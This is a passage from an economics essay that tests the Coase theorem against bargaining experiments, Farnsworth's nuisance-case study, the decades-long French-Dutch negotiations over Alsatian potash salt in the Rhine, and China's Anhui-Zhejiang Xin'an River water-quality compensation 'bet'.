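Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler's 2005 experiment supports a version of the second reading. They first reproduced the gap for mugs with procedures like the earlier ones. They then gave students training, paid practice rounds and anonymity, and used a pricing method that made it best for students to state their true value. The gap disappeared, and they concluded that it came from misunderstandings about the experiment, not from ownership. Gregory Klass and Zeiler argued in 2013 that legal scholars should stop relying on the endowment effect.

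Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden disputed the challenge in 2011. They ran a similar procedure and again found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for lottery tickets. Experience may also reduce the gap outside the laboratory. In 2003, John List found that it was large among inexperienced traders of sports collectibles and small among experienced ones.

Given this dispute, who holds the right is the useful clue to whether a river's polluter and user will agree on a payment. Farnsworth expects a corporation that deals repeatedly in large sums to treat forgone payments like any other cost, since doing otherwise would be expensive. A household that has never sold a bathing place may not treat forgone payments this way, because it has had none of the training or practice rounds that some laboratory subjects get.

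### Where nobody calls the meeting

McAdams's main objection to the Coase experiments is that the experimenters had already invited the students to bargain. Someone who lives beside a smelly dog kennel may never think of offering its owner money. A party that does think of it may pretend not to be interested in meeting, to get a better price.

An Illinois employment programme shows how much it can matter who has to propose a bargain. The state offered $500 when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months, and randomly assigned the money to the worker in one group and the employer in another. Either side could have offered to share the bonus, so by Coase's reasoning it should not have mattered who received it. John Donohue found that people were far more likely to claim the money when it belonged to the worker. Mentioning a state subsidy at the start of an interview may send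 an awkward signal, and many people probably did not know enough about the scheme to raise it.

Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers, the same kinds of neighbours as in Coase's example, in Shasta County, California, where the law made ranchers liable for trespassing cattle in some areas but not in others. They settled their disputes according to local ideas of neighbourly behaviour rather than bargaining from the legal rule as Coase described. Their solutions may still have been efficient.

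### Twenty nuisance cases

After a court rules on a dispute, both sides know who holds the right, they know each other, and each has a lawyer who can draw up a contract. In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) studied twenty cases that had gone to judgment, all nuisance disputes, in which one neighbour's activity bothers another. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained afterwards, and whether they would have done so if the court had ruled the other way.

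The parties had not bargained in any of the twenty cases, and none of the lawyers thought the opposite ruling would have led to bargaining. The lawyers said the parties loathed each other by then or did not regard their rights as something to exchange for money.

The result would prove little without the second question. In the first table of clean-up costs and rights, one of the two rights always left the parties with nothing to agree on. If every court had given the right to the side that valued it more, a Coasean would expect no bargaining. But reversing a ruling that left no bargaining range should create one, so the lawyers' two answers together are hard to reconcile with the simple theorem.

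Three explanations would still fit:

- The gain from a deal was smaller than the cost of arranging one under either ruling.
- Each side would have asked more for the right than the other would pay, as with the household and its bathing place.
- The lawyers guessed wrong about a ruling that never happened.

The first explanation is possible in small disputes between neighbours, though it would have to hold in all twenty. The second is what the endowment effect predicts, and is hard to tell apart from a refusal to put a price on one's rights. The third cannot explain the lack of bargaining after the actual rulings, but it weakens the comparison.

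Farnsworth's twenty cases were not a random sample of nuisance disputes. If they had been, finding no bargain in any of them would make it unlikely that more than about 14% of such disputes end in one. Most neighbours settle or give up long before judgment, and those who don't are likely to be the angriest or the least willing to compromise. A neighbour who looked up earlier rulings and paid for peace and quiet without suing could not appear in the study. Farnsworth accepts much of this criticism, but replies that Coase himself illustrated his argument with litigants of this kind. He adds that bargaining may well be more common among companies in high-stakes cases, such as patent disputes.

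The study is therefore good evidence about people who have fought each other to a verdict but very weak evidence about those who talk first. Enmity may explain the result, but the study cannot separate enmity the lawsuit caused from enmity that existed before it. If the lawsuit caused much of it, the usual advice to settle who holds the right and then let the parties bargain is flawed, because settling the right in court may destroy the goodwill they need to bargain.

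Farnsworth also asked 70 judges about the Coase theorem. Three could state it accurately, and none thought it had ever influenced a decision.

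## French salt in the Rhine

Unlike the neighbours in Farnsworth's cases, France and the Netherlands did bargain. They negotiated for decades over the salt that French mines put into the Rhine, and signed two treaties before going to arbitration over the accounts. *International water negotiations under asymmetry* (Dieperink, 2010) traces the dispute from 1931 to 2004 using official archives and 20 interviews.

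The polluter was the Mines Domaniales de Potasse d'Alsace, a group of 24 potash mines near Mulhouse. For every ton of potassium chloride they extracted for fertiliser, they dug up about 2.2 tons of ordinary salt with no commercial value. Until 1931 they piled the waste beside the mines, where it contaminated the groundwater and the local drinking water. The prefect, the French state's local representative, then let them put more of it into the Rhine to protect the groundwater. The Dutch learned of this by accident, when two waterworks representatives noticed suspiciously large pipes at a French pipe factory.

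The Netherlands gets about 65% of its fresh water from the Rhine. People begin to taste salt at 200 to 300 milligrams of chloride per litre, and high concentrations corrode water pipes. Concentrations above 50 milligrams can harm greenhouse crops.

In 1960, 265 kg of chloride crossed the Dutch border every second. The French mines contributed 85 kg, French and German soda works 55 kg, Ruhr coal mines 45 kg, and households and natural sources 80 kg. The French mines were the largest single source, and their waste was comparatively easy to keep out of the river because it was solid and all in one place. Five countries signed the first treaty and four paid for it, but the core of the bargain was between the main polluter, in France, and the main victim, the Netherlands.

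### Why the victim paid

If talks failed, the mines would keep discharging salt into the river. That suited France because it was cheap, kept the salt away from Alsatian groundwater and protected one of the region's largest employers. The Netherlands would get saltier water. The salt load at the Dutch border rose from 180 kg a second in 1950 to almost 350 in 1970, and in 1972 tap water in Rotterdam and Dordrecht tasted so bad that people bought bottled water from Norway.

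The Dutch first asked their neighbours to freeze the salt load at its 1954 level. France and Germany refused, arguing that the Dutch had salty water because they lived in a low delta with brackish groundwater. This argument mattered because the Dutch were appealing to French responsibility. It would hardly matter in a bargain over money, where a polluter only needs to know what the victim will pay.

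Around 1970, Dutch officials informally gave up the principle that the polluter pays and offered to share the cost. They had few other options, because no binding rule settled which country had the right to the river, and the Dutch government was not sure that an international court would find the discharges unlawful. It also could not find a favour to trade, since it was often on the same side as France in European farm policy. France said that the mines were too poor to pay alone and that others polluted the Rhine too.

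In 1972 ministers agreed that France and Germany would each pay 30% of the cost, the Netherlands 34% and Switzerland 6%. According to Dieperink, Germany paid partly to avoid Dutch complaints about its own salt, and Switzerland paid to show solidarity. The percentages stayed the same through every later change of plan, although the cost changed.

| Plan | Salt kept out of the river | Total cost (million francs) | Dutch share (million francs) |
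|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 agreement | 60 kg a second, stacked on land | 100 | 34 |
| 1976 convention, first stage | 20 kg a second for ten years, injected underground | 132 | 45 |
| French proposal, rejected in 1988 | 60 kg a second until 1998, stacked on land | 816 | 278 |
| 1991 protocol | Only when the river is too salty at the Dutch border | Up to 400, plus about 100 for works in the Netherlands | Up to 170 |

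The *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1985) contains the terms that ministers signed in Bonn on 3 December 1976. France had to cut chloride discharges on its territory by at least 60 kg a second in stages, starting with a cut of 20 kg a second. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland would pay their shares of the 132 million francs as lump sums, and France would cover the remaining 30%. Luxembourg, the fifth signatory, paid nothing.

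### Was the clean-up worth its cost?

A working group put the damage to the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders. Dieperink does not say what period this covers, and whether the 1972 plan was worth its cost depends on it. If it is a yearly figure and damage is proportional to the amount of salt, keeping back 60 of the 350 kg a second would have saved about 4.3 million guilders a year. The plan would have cost about 34 million guilders, so it would have paid for itself in about eight years. If the 25 million was the total damage over many years, the plan was not worth its cost.

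The first stage of the 1976 convention looks much worse. Even if the damage estimate is yearly, the stage would have cost about 45 million guilders and saved about 14 million over its ten years. The conversion from francs uses the rates at which both currencies later joined the euro. The franc was worth more guilders in the 1970s, so the real comparison was even less favourable. The damage estimate probably understates the benefit, since it leaves out German waterworks and salt does more harm once people can taste it. But the benefit would have to be about three times as large to cover the cost, so it is not clear that the two main parties had anything to gain from this stage.

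The French share is also puzzling. A polluter free to discharge need not accept less than its whole clean-up cost, yet France agreed to bear 30%. The other countries' contributions were lump sums, so France also had to cover any overrun. It had tried to make the others liable for extra costs, but they refused. Either France wanted something outside the bargain, such as good relations with its neighbours, or signing committed it to less than it seemed to.

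### Seven years to ratify

The treaty could not take effect until every signatory had approved it. The entry *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution by chlorides* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the four signatories other than France had done so by December 1978. France approved it in February 1984.

The Dutch, Germans and Swiss had paid soon after signing, although the treaty required no payment until three months after it came into force. They hoped to hurry France along, but paying early gave France no incentive to start work. In December 1979 the French government decided not to put the treaty to parliament because it feared defeat. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador. Switzerland took its money back in 1981, while the Dutch and Germans left theirs in Paris to show that they had not given up.

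The opposition came from Alsace, where local authorities and environmental groups feared that brine injected underground would spoil the groundwater. The region already had high unemployment, and motorways and power plants had spoiled its landscape. The French government would have received the foreign money while Alsace bore the risk, a division that a model with two countries leaves out. If the injection caused damage, the treaty promised only consultations about a contribution. France later proposed an internationally financed industry to process the salt, which might have made injection acceptable in Alsace. The other countries refused because it would have distorted the salt market.

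A scientific committee then concluded that injection was possible, and France ratified after proposing amendments. All five countries had to approve the amendments too. The Netherlands was the last to do so, on 5 July 1985, so France did not cause the final 17 months of delay.

The parties had argued for ten years about injecting brine into deep rock. In February 1986 engineers stopped drilling at one site because the rock could not absorb enough, and protesters occupied the other. France met the first target in 1987 by stacking 15 kg of salt a second at the mines and counting a reduction of 5 kg a second from a factory that had closed.

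### The growers go to court

In 1974, three Dutch growers asked the Rotterdam district court to declare the discharges illegal and make the mines compensate them. Reinwater, a Dutch clean-water foundation, supported them. The court ruled on 8 January 1979. Lammers discussed the decision in *New International Legal Developments Concerning the Pollution of the Rhine* (1980) and urged the Dutch government to take France to the International Court of Justice, but the government never did. The growers' case lasted more than ten years, and they won several favourable rulings.

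After these rulings, the mines might have to pay for the harm they did even without a treaty, which gave Dutch users another way to get money. The growers had also begun to use rainwater and hardier crops, which reduced the damage. The Dutch government therefore needed a treaty less than before. France had more use for one, because it could point to the agreed measures when Dutch water companies sued the mines in French courts.

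### Less harm from the same salt

For the second stage, France planned to stack the salt until 1998 and then release it gradually into the river. The Dutch minister rejected the plan in October 1988, saying that other chemical pollution now mattered more and that the price was high for a temporary measure. According to *The Chlorides Convention*, the Rhine commission's (ICPR) own account, ministers found the plan too inefficient and too costly.

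The Dutch water companies protested that the government had saved 100 million guilders while they would have to invest another 300 million to meet their standards for drinking water. If they were right, the plan was worth about 25 million guilders more than its total cost of about 275 million, and the Netherlands would have paid only a third of that cost. The 300 million figure came from a lobby, so it may be too high. The dispute also suggests why a government might refuse a deal that benefits its country, since the ministry would have paid for the stacking while the water companies paid to deal with salty water.

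Under pressure from the companies, the government reopened the talks, and in September 1991 the five countries signed the *Additional Protocol to the Convention on the Protection of the Rhine* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994). The mines would begin stacking salt only when the river at the Dutch border had stayed above 200 milligrams per litre for 24 hours and forecasters expected the flow to keep falling. They could discharge the stored salt later if the river stayed within the limit. Roughly the same amount of salt would reach the sea, but more of it would travel when the river had enough water to dilute it.

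The protocol also paid for work in the Netherlands, where a polder had been draining brackish water into Lake IJssel near a water company's intake. Pumping that water into the sea instead would lower the chloride in the lake by about 30 milligrams per litre. The other countries paid two thirds of the cost, so the upstream parties were paying the Netherlands to reduce some of the harm it suffered. This fits Coase's point that the party who suffers the harm can sometimes reduce it more cheaply than the party who causes it.

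The whole package could cost at most about 500 million francs, compared with 816 million for the French plan. (Dieperink says that it was 500 million cheaper, but that seems to be its cost and not the saving.)

### Quarrelling over the refund

The protocol limited French spending to 400 million francs and set a limit for each year, beyond which France could stop storing salt. These limits protected France against dry years, when the river would be salty for months. The years that followed were wet, and the mines stored 960,199 tons of salt, compared with the 4.5 million or so that the negotiators had expected.

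Germany and Switzerland stopped paying around 1995, but the Netherlands continued and eventually paid 135.7 million francs. The protocol set storage costs at 61.5 francs a ton, and the Dutch used that rate to claim a refund of 102.3 million francs before interest. France replied that each ton had actually cost about 167.5 francs, because it had spread its fixed costs over so little salt, and offered 55.8 million.

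The countries went to arbitration. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004), the tribunal unanimously adopted the Dutch rate. It set the refund at 128.9 million francs including interest, of which France had to pay 118.9 million (about €18.1 million) immediately. France kept the other 10 million in reserve for any rise in the cost of removing the salt.

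The Dutch had also invoked the polluter-pays principle, which they had given up three decades earlier. The tribunal held that the principle was not part of general international law and that the protocol had adopted a different solution.

Gilbert Guillaume, the French arbitrator, voted for the award but called the result unreasonable. He estimated the true cost at about 160 million francs, of which the Netherlands would pay 21% instead of the agreed 34%, and France 57% instead of 30%. The negotiators had agreed on percentages but tied them to a fixed price per ton, which divided the cost as intended only if the mines stored roughly as much as expected.

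### What was missing in 1972

By 1972 the countries had a commission that met every year, an agreed list of where the salt came from, and a victim willing to pay. But nobody, including France, knew what the clean-up would cost, and a year later the estimate for stacking the salt was five times higher. The problem was different with Ohio Electric, which was hard to bargain with because it had private information.

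The French government also could not be sure of delivering what it had signed. The convention allowed either side to demand arbitration, but that clause had no force until France ratified, so it could not be used against a refusal to ratify. It did work later, in a dispute over money already paid.

By the time the countries had an agreement they could keep, the salt problem was already shrinking. Dieperink attributes most of the fall in salt to cuts in other discharges and to milder winters, which reduced the need for road salt. Storage kept back only about 3.8 kg of salt a second on average, although it helped on the worst days. The last mine closed in 2004.

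### Pollution at other borders

Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) gives broader evidence than a single dispute can, because it compared pollution at United Nations monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. She concluded that free riding, in which upstream countries ignore the harm they do downstream, may substantially increase pollution. Van der Laan and Moes cite a figure of 40% extra pollution just upstream of borders, which comes from her 2002 article. The European Union is apparently an exception, though two of its founding members were slow to settle the salt dispute.

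Her estimates change when she allows for differences between countries, so the 40% is uncertain. Without that adjustment, a country that neglects all its rivers and happens to have many border stations could appear to be free riding.

Border pollution is still a better measure of cooperation than a count of treaties. In a later paper on trade, Sigman points out that countries may cooperate without a treaty, or sign one that does not constrain them. For more than eight years, the salt convention did not constrain its signatories. Sigman found limited support for the idea that countries that trade more cooperate better over pollution.

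The selection of stations may bias the comparison. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) studied what data governments reported on European rivers between 1965 and 2005. Governments reported more on rivers that cross from one country into another, and less in basins under heavy environmental pressure. If the same is true of the United Nations data, dirty domestic rivers are more likely to be missing than dirty cross-border rivers, which would exaggerate the difference in pollution between the two kinds of river.

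Dams are harder to leave out of the records. Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found that dams are more common in parts of river basins upstream of a foreign country, which suggests that governments give less weight to costs across the border. They found suggestive evidence that treaties and multilateral finance reduce this tendency.

A common government does not solve the problem either. In US research described by Hutchinson (2013), water was dirtier downstream of states that ran their own programmes under the Clean Water Act, and counties on state borders released more toxic pollution than others. The difference in water quality was about 4%, much less than the estimate for international borders, although the two studies measured pollution differently.

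These studies cannot show how many worthwhile bargains failed, because they do not compare the gain from less pollution with the cost of negotiating. The Rhine agreement was unusual mainly in how long it took, since the victim often pays when countries make deals over one-way pollution. Dieperink cites a count by Shlomi Dinar in which downstream countries used side payments in 22 of 27 such treaties.

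## The Xin'an River agreement between Anhui and Zhejiang

In 2012, with the central government's help, the eastern Chinese provinces of Anhui and Zhejiang signed China's first agreement between provinces to pay for clean river water. Unlike France and the Netherlands, they have a government above them that can press them to settle or pay part of the bill itself.

The Xin'an River rises in Huangshan, a mountainous prefecture in Anhui, and carries almost 7 billion cubic metres of water a year into Qiandao Lake in Zhejiang, about 68% of the lake's inflow. The lake provides drinking water for the area around Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, where output per head in 2018 was three times Huangshan's. Development Asia's *Improving Watershed Management through Eco Compensation*, an explainer from the Asian Development Bank, lists algal blooms in the lake in 1998, 1999, 2004, 2005 and 2007.

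The provinces have equal rank, so neither could order the other to act. Anhui thought those who benefit from clean water should pay for it. Zhejiang thought it was already entitled to clean water, and that the national government should pay for any work upstream out of the large taxes it collected from Zhejiang. Years of meetings, including one in 2001 mediated by a vice-minister, produced no agreement.

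Anhui revived the talks in 2006, and Zhejiang responded by proposing what Chinese officials call a bet. Zhejiang would pay Anhui if the water at the border met an agreed standard, and Anhui would pay Zhejiang if it did not.

### How the provinces measure the water

The result of the bet depends on an index, P:

P = K × (w₁C₁/B₁ + w₂C₂/B₂ + w₃C₃/B₃ + w₄C₄/B₄)

- C is the year's average level at the border of each of four indicators: the permanganate index (a measure of organic matter), ammonia nitrogen, total phosphorus and total nitrogen.
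- B is the benchmark, the average level of the same indicator over three earlier years.
- w is the weight of each indicator, and the four weights add up to 1.
- K is a number below 1 that gives Anhui some leeway.

Anhui wins if P is 1 or less. A station at the border takes readings every hour, according to China Daily.

In the first round all the weights were 0.25 and K was 0.85. If water quality matched the benchmark years, P would be 0.85 and Zhejiang would pay Anhui. All four indicators could rise by 17% before Anhui had to pay Zhejiang instead. Total nitrogen alone could rise by 70% if the other three stayed level.

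Nitrogen was the most disputed part of the standard. It feeds algae, and Chinese standards count total nitrogen in lakes but not in rivers. Zhejiang wanted to apply the lake standard to the Xin'an, but Anhui, where nitrogen was a serious problem, refused. The provinces ended up comparing the river's water quality with its own past levels, and they included nitrogen in the comparison.

The terms then became stricter. The table gives the sums in millions of yuan a year.

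| Round | Benchmark years | K | Zhejiang pays if Anhui meets the standard | Anhui pays if it misses | Central government pays Anhui |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 2008–2010 | 0.85 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 2015–2017 | 2012–2014 | 0.89 | 100, or 200 if P is 0.95 or less | 100 | About 300 |
| 2018–2020 | 2015–2017 | 0.90 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The fund raised 4.4 billion yuan from 2012 to 2019, including 1.3 billion from Anhui. If Zhejiang matched that, the central government gave the remaining 1.8 billion, or 900 million in each of the first two rounds. It had already given 250 million in 2010 and 2011, before the agreement began.

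In June 2023 the provinces signed a five-year agreement. Each province contributes 400 to 600 million yuan a year to a total of 1 billion, which grows with the two provinces' GDP from the second year, according to the China News Service report *（长江十年行）浙皖携手，一江秀水向东流* (王 and 鲍, 2026). The total had reached 1.11 billion by 2026, according to figures from Anhui's finance department reported in *超70亿元生态环保领域转移支付资金下达* (朱, 2026). The provinces have also added an index of industry and skilled workers, which measures whether Huangshan is developing its economy while protecting the river.

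### The bet as a bargain

Let c be what it costs Anhui each year to meet the standard, and d the yearly damage to Zhejiang if Anhui misses it. In the first round, the payoffs in millions of yuan were:

| | Anhui meets the standard | Anhui misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 400 − c | 200 |
| Zhejiang | −100 | 100 − d |

Anhui received the central government's 300 million whatever the result, so that sum is in both of its payoffs. By meeting the standard, Anhui earns 100 million and avoids paying 100 million, so it does better to comply if the cost of doing so, c, is at most 200 million. With an ordinary payment of 100 million for clean water and no penalty for missing the standard, it would do better to comply only if c were at most 100 million.

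If d is below 200 million, Zhejiang does better when Anhui fails. Even if d is larger, once the water is clean Zhejiang would rather have a standard that Anhui narrowly misses, so it helps that both provinces have to accept the readings.

Under the bet, the two provinces also do not have to decide who owns the river. Zhejiang pays when the water is clean, as if Anhui had a right to pollute, and Anhui pays when it is dirty, as if Zhejiang had a right to clean water. Because the payment could go either way, Zhejiang could pay without conceding that Anhui had a right to pollute.

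The provinces' dispute over rights then became a dispute over the water-quality standard. If Anhui meets the standard with probability q, it can expect 100 × (2q − 1) million yuan a year from Zhejiang. That is 80 million if q is 90%, nothing if q is 50%, and a loss if q is lower. A lenient standard therefore gives Anhui most of the money that a right to pollute would bring, and a strict one gives most of it to Zhejiang. So it makes sense that the provinces fought so hard over nitrogen. Anhui has met the standard every year, so it is not yet known whether it would pay Zhejiang if it failed.

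### Effort that Zhejiang cannot see

Zhejiang pays according to the quality of the water that arrives, so it does not need to know how many pig farms Huangshan has closed or whether the city's treatment plants run at night. Anhui bears the risk that the water will fail the test despite its efforts, because a dry summer can concentrate the waste and heavy rain can wash fertiliser off the fields. A clean-up that raises the chance of passing from 40% to 90% is therefore worth only 100 million yuan to Anhui, half of the 200 million yuan difference between passing and failing.

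Averaging four indicators also leaves Anhui free to cut whichever is cheapest to reduce. From 2012 to 2017, total nitrogen rose while the other three indicators fell, with some fluctuations, and Anhui passed every assessment. In the third round, the weights on total nitrogen and phosphorus rose to 0.28 each, and the weights on the other two fell to 0.22 each.

Each new benchmark was the average of the previous round, so cutting pollution by 1% in one round lowered the limit for the next by about 1%. Zhejiang could also use the results to judge how much more Anhui could manage, which a polluter would normally keep to itself. A Zhejiang negotiator told interviewers that colleagues had done this after the first round, and had then opened by asking for more than they wanted. An upstream government that expects this has a reason to clean up less than it could.

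Enforcement was easier than on the Rhine. Both provinces paid into a common fund, so if the money went in before the result was known, the loser couldn't keep it. They didn't have to rely on the value of future dealings, as two countries with no court above them would. They also answered to the same central government. But that government wanted its first scheme of this kind to succeed, which made it a less impartial judge. One official in Beijing suggested to interviewers that someone might have adjusted the published values of P to make the agreement look successful, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

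### Money from a third party

The central government could enlarge the feasible set, which no transfer between the provinces can do. If a clean-up costs 120 and prevents damage of 100, the two parties alone cannot reach a deal. If a government offers the upstream party 50 for signing and cleaning, that party needs only 70 from its neighbour, which will pay up to 100. On the graph of payoffs, the grant moves the edge for a clean river out by 50. A deal is possible if the clean-up cost is no more than the damage prevented plus the grant.

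The two parties now share a gain of 30, but the deal cost taxpayers 50. The deal is worthwhile for the country only if people outside the talks value the clean river at 20 or more.

If the clean-up costs 70, a bargaining range exists without any grant, but outside money can still help when both sides claim the right. An upstream party that refuses to pay for cleaning and a downstream party that refuses to pay for clean water each demand a payoff of 0, but their combined payoff from a clean river is −70. A grant of 70 meets both demands. In the example with square-root benefits, the two countries' claims exceeded what the river could yield by 0.236, so a grant of 0.236 would have been enough.

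The grant changes the bargaining range only if it depends on the agreement. If the upstream party would get the money anyway, the grant makes it equally better off with or without a deal.

Zhejiang did refuse to pay without central money, as Development Asia reports, and so did Guangdong, the downstream province in a similar scheme on the Dong River. In the payoffs above, the 300 million also affected Anhui's decisions. If Anhui was free to pollute, it would sign without that money only when meeting the standard cost 100 million or less. With the money, Anhui would sign whatever the cost, and would meet the standard if that cost 200 million or less.

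The central government could have achieved more cleanup by paying the 300 million only if Anhui met the standard, since Anhui would then have signed and complied at any cost up to 400 million. But an upstream prefecture has to build its sewers before the water improves, and a grant that depended on the result could have been lost in a bad year.

### What Anhui spent

All these thresholds are far below what Huangshan reports spending. From 2012 to 2019 it put 14.6 billion yuan into the clean-up, about 1.8 billion a year, compared with a whole city budget of 18.6 billion in 2018. Zhejiang's payments covered about 9% of the total and the central government's about 12%. Huangshan borrowed much of the rest, including 5.6 billion from the China Development Bank.

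By 2026 the total had passed 30 billion, according to *长江十年行|长江安徽段十年之变* (2026), a report from the Anhui news outlet 大皖新闻. According to the same report, the prefecture closed, moved or phased out nearly 500 polluting firms and projects, removed 5,993 fish cages from the river and moved more than 3,000 fishing households into other work.

沈 and 赵 (2022) wrote that Anhui had received 5.7 billion yuan in compensation over ten years. That figure probably includes money Anhui put in itself, because in the first three rounds Zhejiang paid at most 1.5 billion yuan and the central government about 2.05 billion.

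Huangshan also forgoes income by protecting the river. Yu and Chen (2020), in *Interventional Impacts of Watershed Ecological Compensation on Regional Economic Differences*, cite an estimate that this protection lowered the city's GDP per head by 2.93% between 2012 and 2016. For 1.4 million people, at the 2018 GDP per head of 46,000 yuan, that would be about 1.9 billion yuan a year.

Neither sum equals the c in the table. Huangshan's 293 projects included support for service industries and sewage works that serve its own people, who also drink from the river. Some of the spending would have happened without any agreement. Even so, the spending was so much larger than the bet that the bet can explain only a small part of the clean-up. At its largest, in the third round, the bet made a difference of 400 million a year to Anhui.

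Zhejiang could have afforded to pay far more. A payment of 1.8 billion yuan a year would have been about 0.13% of Hangzhou's 2018 GDP. Clean water is also worth a lot downstream. 王 and 鲍 report that drinks companies in Chun'an, the county around the lake, had sales of over 21.4 billion yuan in 2025. If dirtier water reduced those sales by 1%, the companies would lose 214 million yuan, more than Zhejiang paid in any year of the first three rounds.

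### Why Anhui signed anyway

National policy had already changed what would happen without a deal. From 2006 Beijing gave local governments binding targets for water pollution, and in 2010 it banned development around the Yellow Mountain. In 2015 it made all of Huangshan a conservation zone that had to keep its water in China's top two quality classes. Anhui gave environmental targets more weight when judging Huangshan's officials than when judging those in most richer prefectures.

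If Huangshan has to clean the river whatever happens, the disagreement point moves from (0, −d) to (−c, 0). Anhui gains from any payment, since it can't avoid the cleanup cost by refusing a deal. Zhejiang gains nothing by paying, because it gets the clean water anyway. By that logic, Zhejiang should have stopped paying once the rules were strict enough to require the cleanup. It may have kept paying because the agreement covers nitrogen, which isn't part of the river classes, or because Beijing expected it to.

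Anhui's weak position became clear in the third round, when central government funding ended and the standard rose. Officials told interviewers that Anhui's party secretary had tried to hold out by not signing. But Xi Jinping had personally called in 2011 for the two provinces to cooperate, and the scheme was too prominent to be allowed to fail, so Anhui signed.

The agreement has lasted, although Huangshan officials said in 2019 that they felt trapped and it was reasonable then to doubt its future. The yearly fund has grown from 400 million yuan in the third round to more than 1 billion, all of it from the two provinces. The central government's money was needed to start the agreement but not to continue it, though the central government kept its authority throughout. There is no evidence in the record that Zhejiang's payments alone would have persuaded Anhui to limit its pollution if it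 had been free to pollute.

The people who gave up their livelihoods were not parties to the agreement. 谢, 毛 and 沈 (2022) note in *流域上游居民接受生态补偿意愿及其偏好研究* that upstream residents seldom receive any of the compensation money. In Alsace, too, the government would have received the money while local people bore the risk.

### Whether the river got cleaner

The official record is excellent. *“新安江模式”闪耀生态文明之光* (罗, 2026), an Anhui Daily report, gives a P of 0.71 for 2025, about 15% better than the year before, and says that the water at the border has been in the second-best class for 14 years running. But the river was already in that class in 2012, the first year of the agreement, before most of the projects could have had any effect. The river classes also leave out total nitrogen, so they are a poor guide to algae in the lake.

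*Combating Cross-Border Externalities* (Chen, Graff-Zivin and colleagues, 2022) estimates the scheme's effect by comparing how emissions changed between 2007 and 2013 at upstream firms and at firms elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change at firms elsewhere to estimate what would have happened upstream without the scheme. Upstream firms cut their water pollution after 2011, partly by producing less and partly by polluting less per unit. The effect was stronger closer to the river and to the provincial border.

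But some firms left the area covered by the agreement, and new ones opened in neighbouring prefectures, where pollution rose most in the places that gained the most firms. A study that uses these neighbours as its comparison group would therefore overstate the agreement's effect. If emissions fell by 20 upstream and rose by 10 next door because firms moved, the study would report an effect of 30, although total emissions fell by only 10.

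胡, 林 and 陈 (2022), in *流域横向生态补偿政策的水环境效益评估*, used data on 26 cities in the two provinces from 2000 to 2019. They used synthetic control, which compares a city covered by the policy with a weighted mix of other cities that matched it beforehand. They found that the first two rounds improved the basin's water environment, but the third had a negative effect upstream. They valued the average gain in the river's capacity to purify water at 3.19 billion yuan and the average loss in products such as food at 1.34 billion, though such estimates depend heavily on how researchers price nature.

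The negative result coincides with the end of central funding, but it is hard to attribute to it because the data include only two years of the third round and the benchmarks and weights changed at the same time. The comparison cities are also in the same two provinces, so some of them may have taken in firms that left Huangshan.

胡 and colleagues also found that the effect began two years before the official start. Central government money was already arriving by then, so this may be a real early effect, but the river could equally have been improving for other reasons.

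吕, 凡 and 王 (2025), in *半市场化环保激励与生态恢复*, used satellite data to compare townships and found better ecological quality on land in the upstream area. They attribute this to replanting, a change in the mix of industries and limits on firms' emissions. The effect was stronger in townships near the river or with many streams.

### What it did to firms and incomes

景 and 张 (2021), in *跨界流域横向生态补偿与企业全要素生产率*, found that Huangshan's firms became more productive after the agreement, except in capital-intensive industries, where it held productivity back. Tax breaks and subsidies account for part of the gain, so public budgets paid for some of it. We also cannot learn much from this result about the firms that closed.

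Yu and Chen instead studied income inequality with the Theil index, a standard measure. They used data from before 2012 to forecast how the gap between Huangshan and Hangzhou would have developed. The actual index was 46% above the forecast in 2013, 4% above it in 2016 and 19% above it in 2018. For the gap between Huangshan and 14 other Anhui cities, the index was 15% to 30% above the forecast throughout.

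Their forecast has no comparison group, so it attributes every change after 2012 to the scheme, including the boom in Hangzhou's technology companies. The Theil index for the two cities rose by 62% in a single year, which is hard to explain by a fund of 500 million yuan. The index also measures the size of a gap but not its direction. Huangshan was clearly falling behind Hangzhou, but it ranked seventh of Anhui's 16 prefectures in GDP per head in 2018, so a wider gap with the other Anhui cities could mean it was pulling ahead of them.

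Newer figures are more favorable to Huangshan. 罗 reports that its GDP grew by 6.4% in 2025, the fastest rate in Anhui, and that its number of high-tech firms rose from 48 in 2012 to 452. These figures also lack a comparison group.

### Too many policies at once

Within a few years of the agreement, Huangshan also came under the development ban, the stricter targets and the new rules for judging its officials. Almost every evaluation compares Huangshan with places that had no agreement. If those places also had none of the other policies, the comparison measures the combined effect of all four.

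Firms near the river and the border cut their pollution most. Neither the development ban, which centred on the mountain, nor the targets, which covered the whole prefecture, obviously explains this. A local government trying to improve the reading at one station would focus on those firms. The pattern is some evidence that this happened, but it is weaker evidence if officials simply found the national targets easiest to enforce there.

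Later schemes on other rivers offer a further check. Chen and colleagues found that similar agreements in nine other basins that cross provincial borders also reduced pollution upstream. The effect was larger where the downstream area was much richer than the upstream one, as one would expect if payments matter, since a given sum is then easier for the payer to afford and worth more to the recipient. Such agreements have since spread to 32 basins in 24 provinces, according to 法治网's *用法治笔墨绘就新安山水“永续青绿”* (2026), a Legal Daily report. All of them are in China, so they cannot show whether a bet like this would hold between two governments with no higher authority above them.
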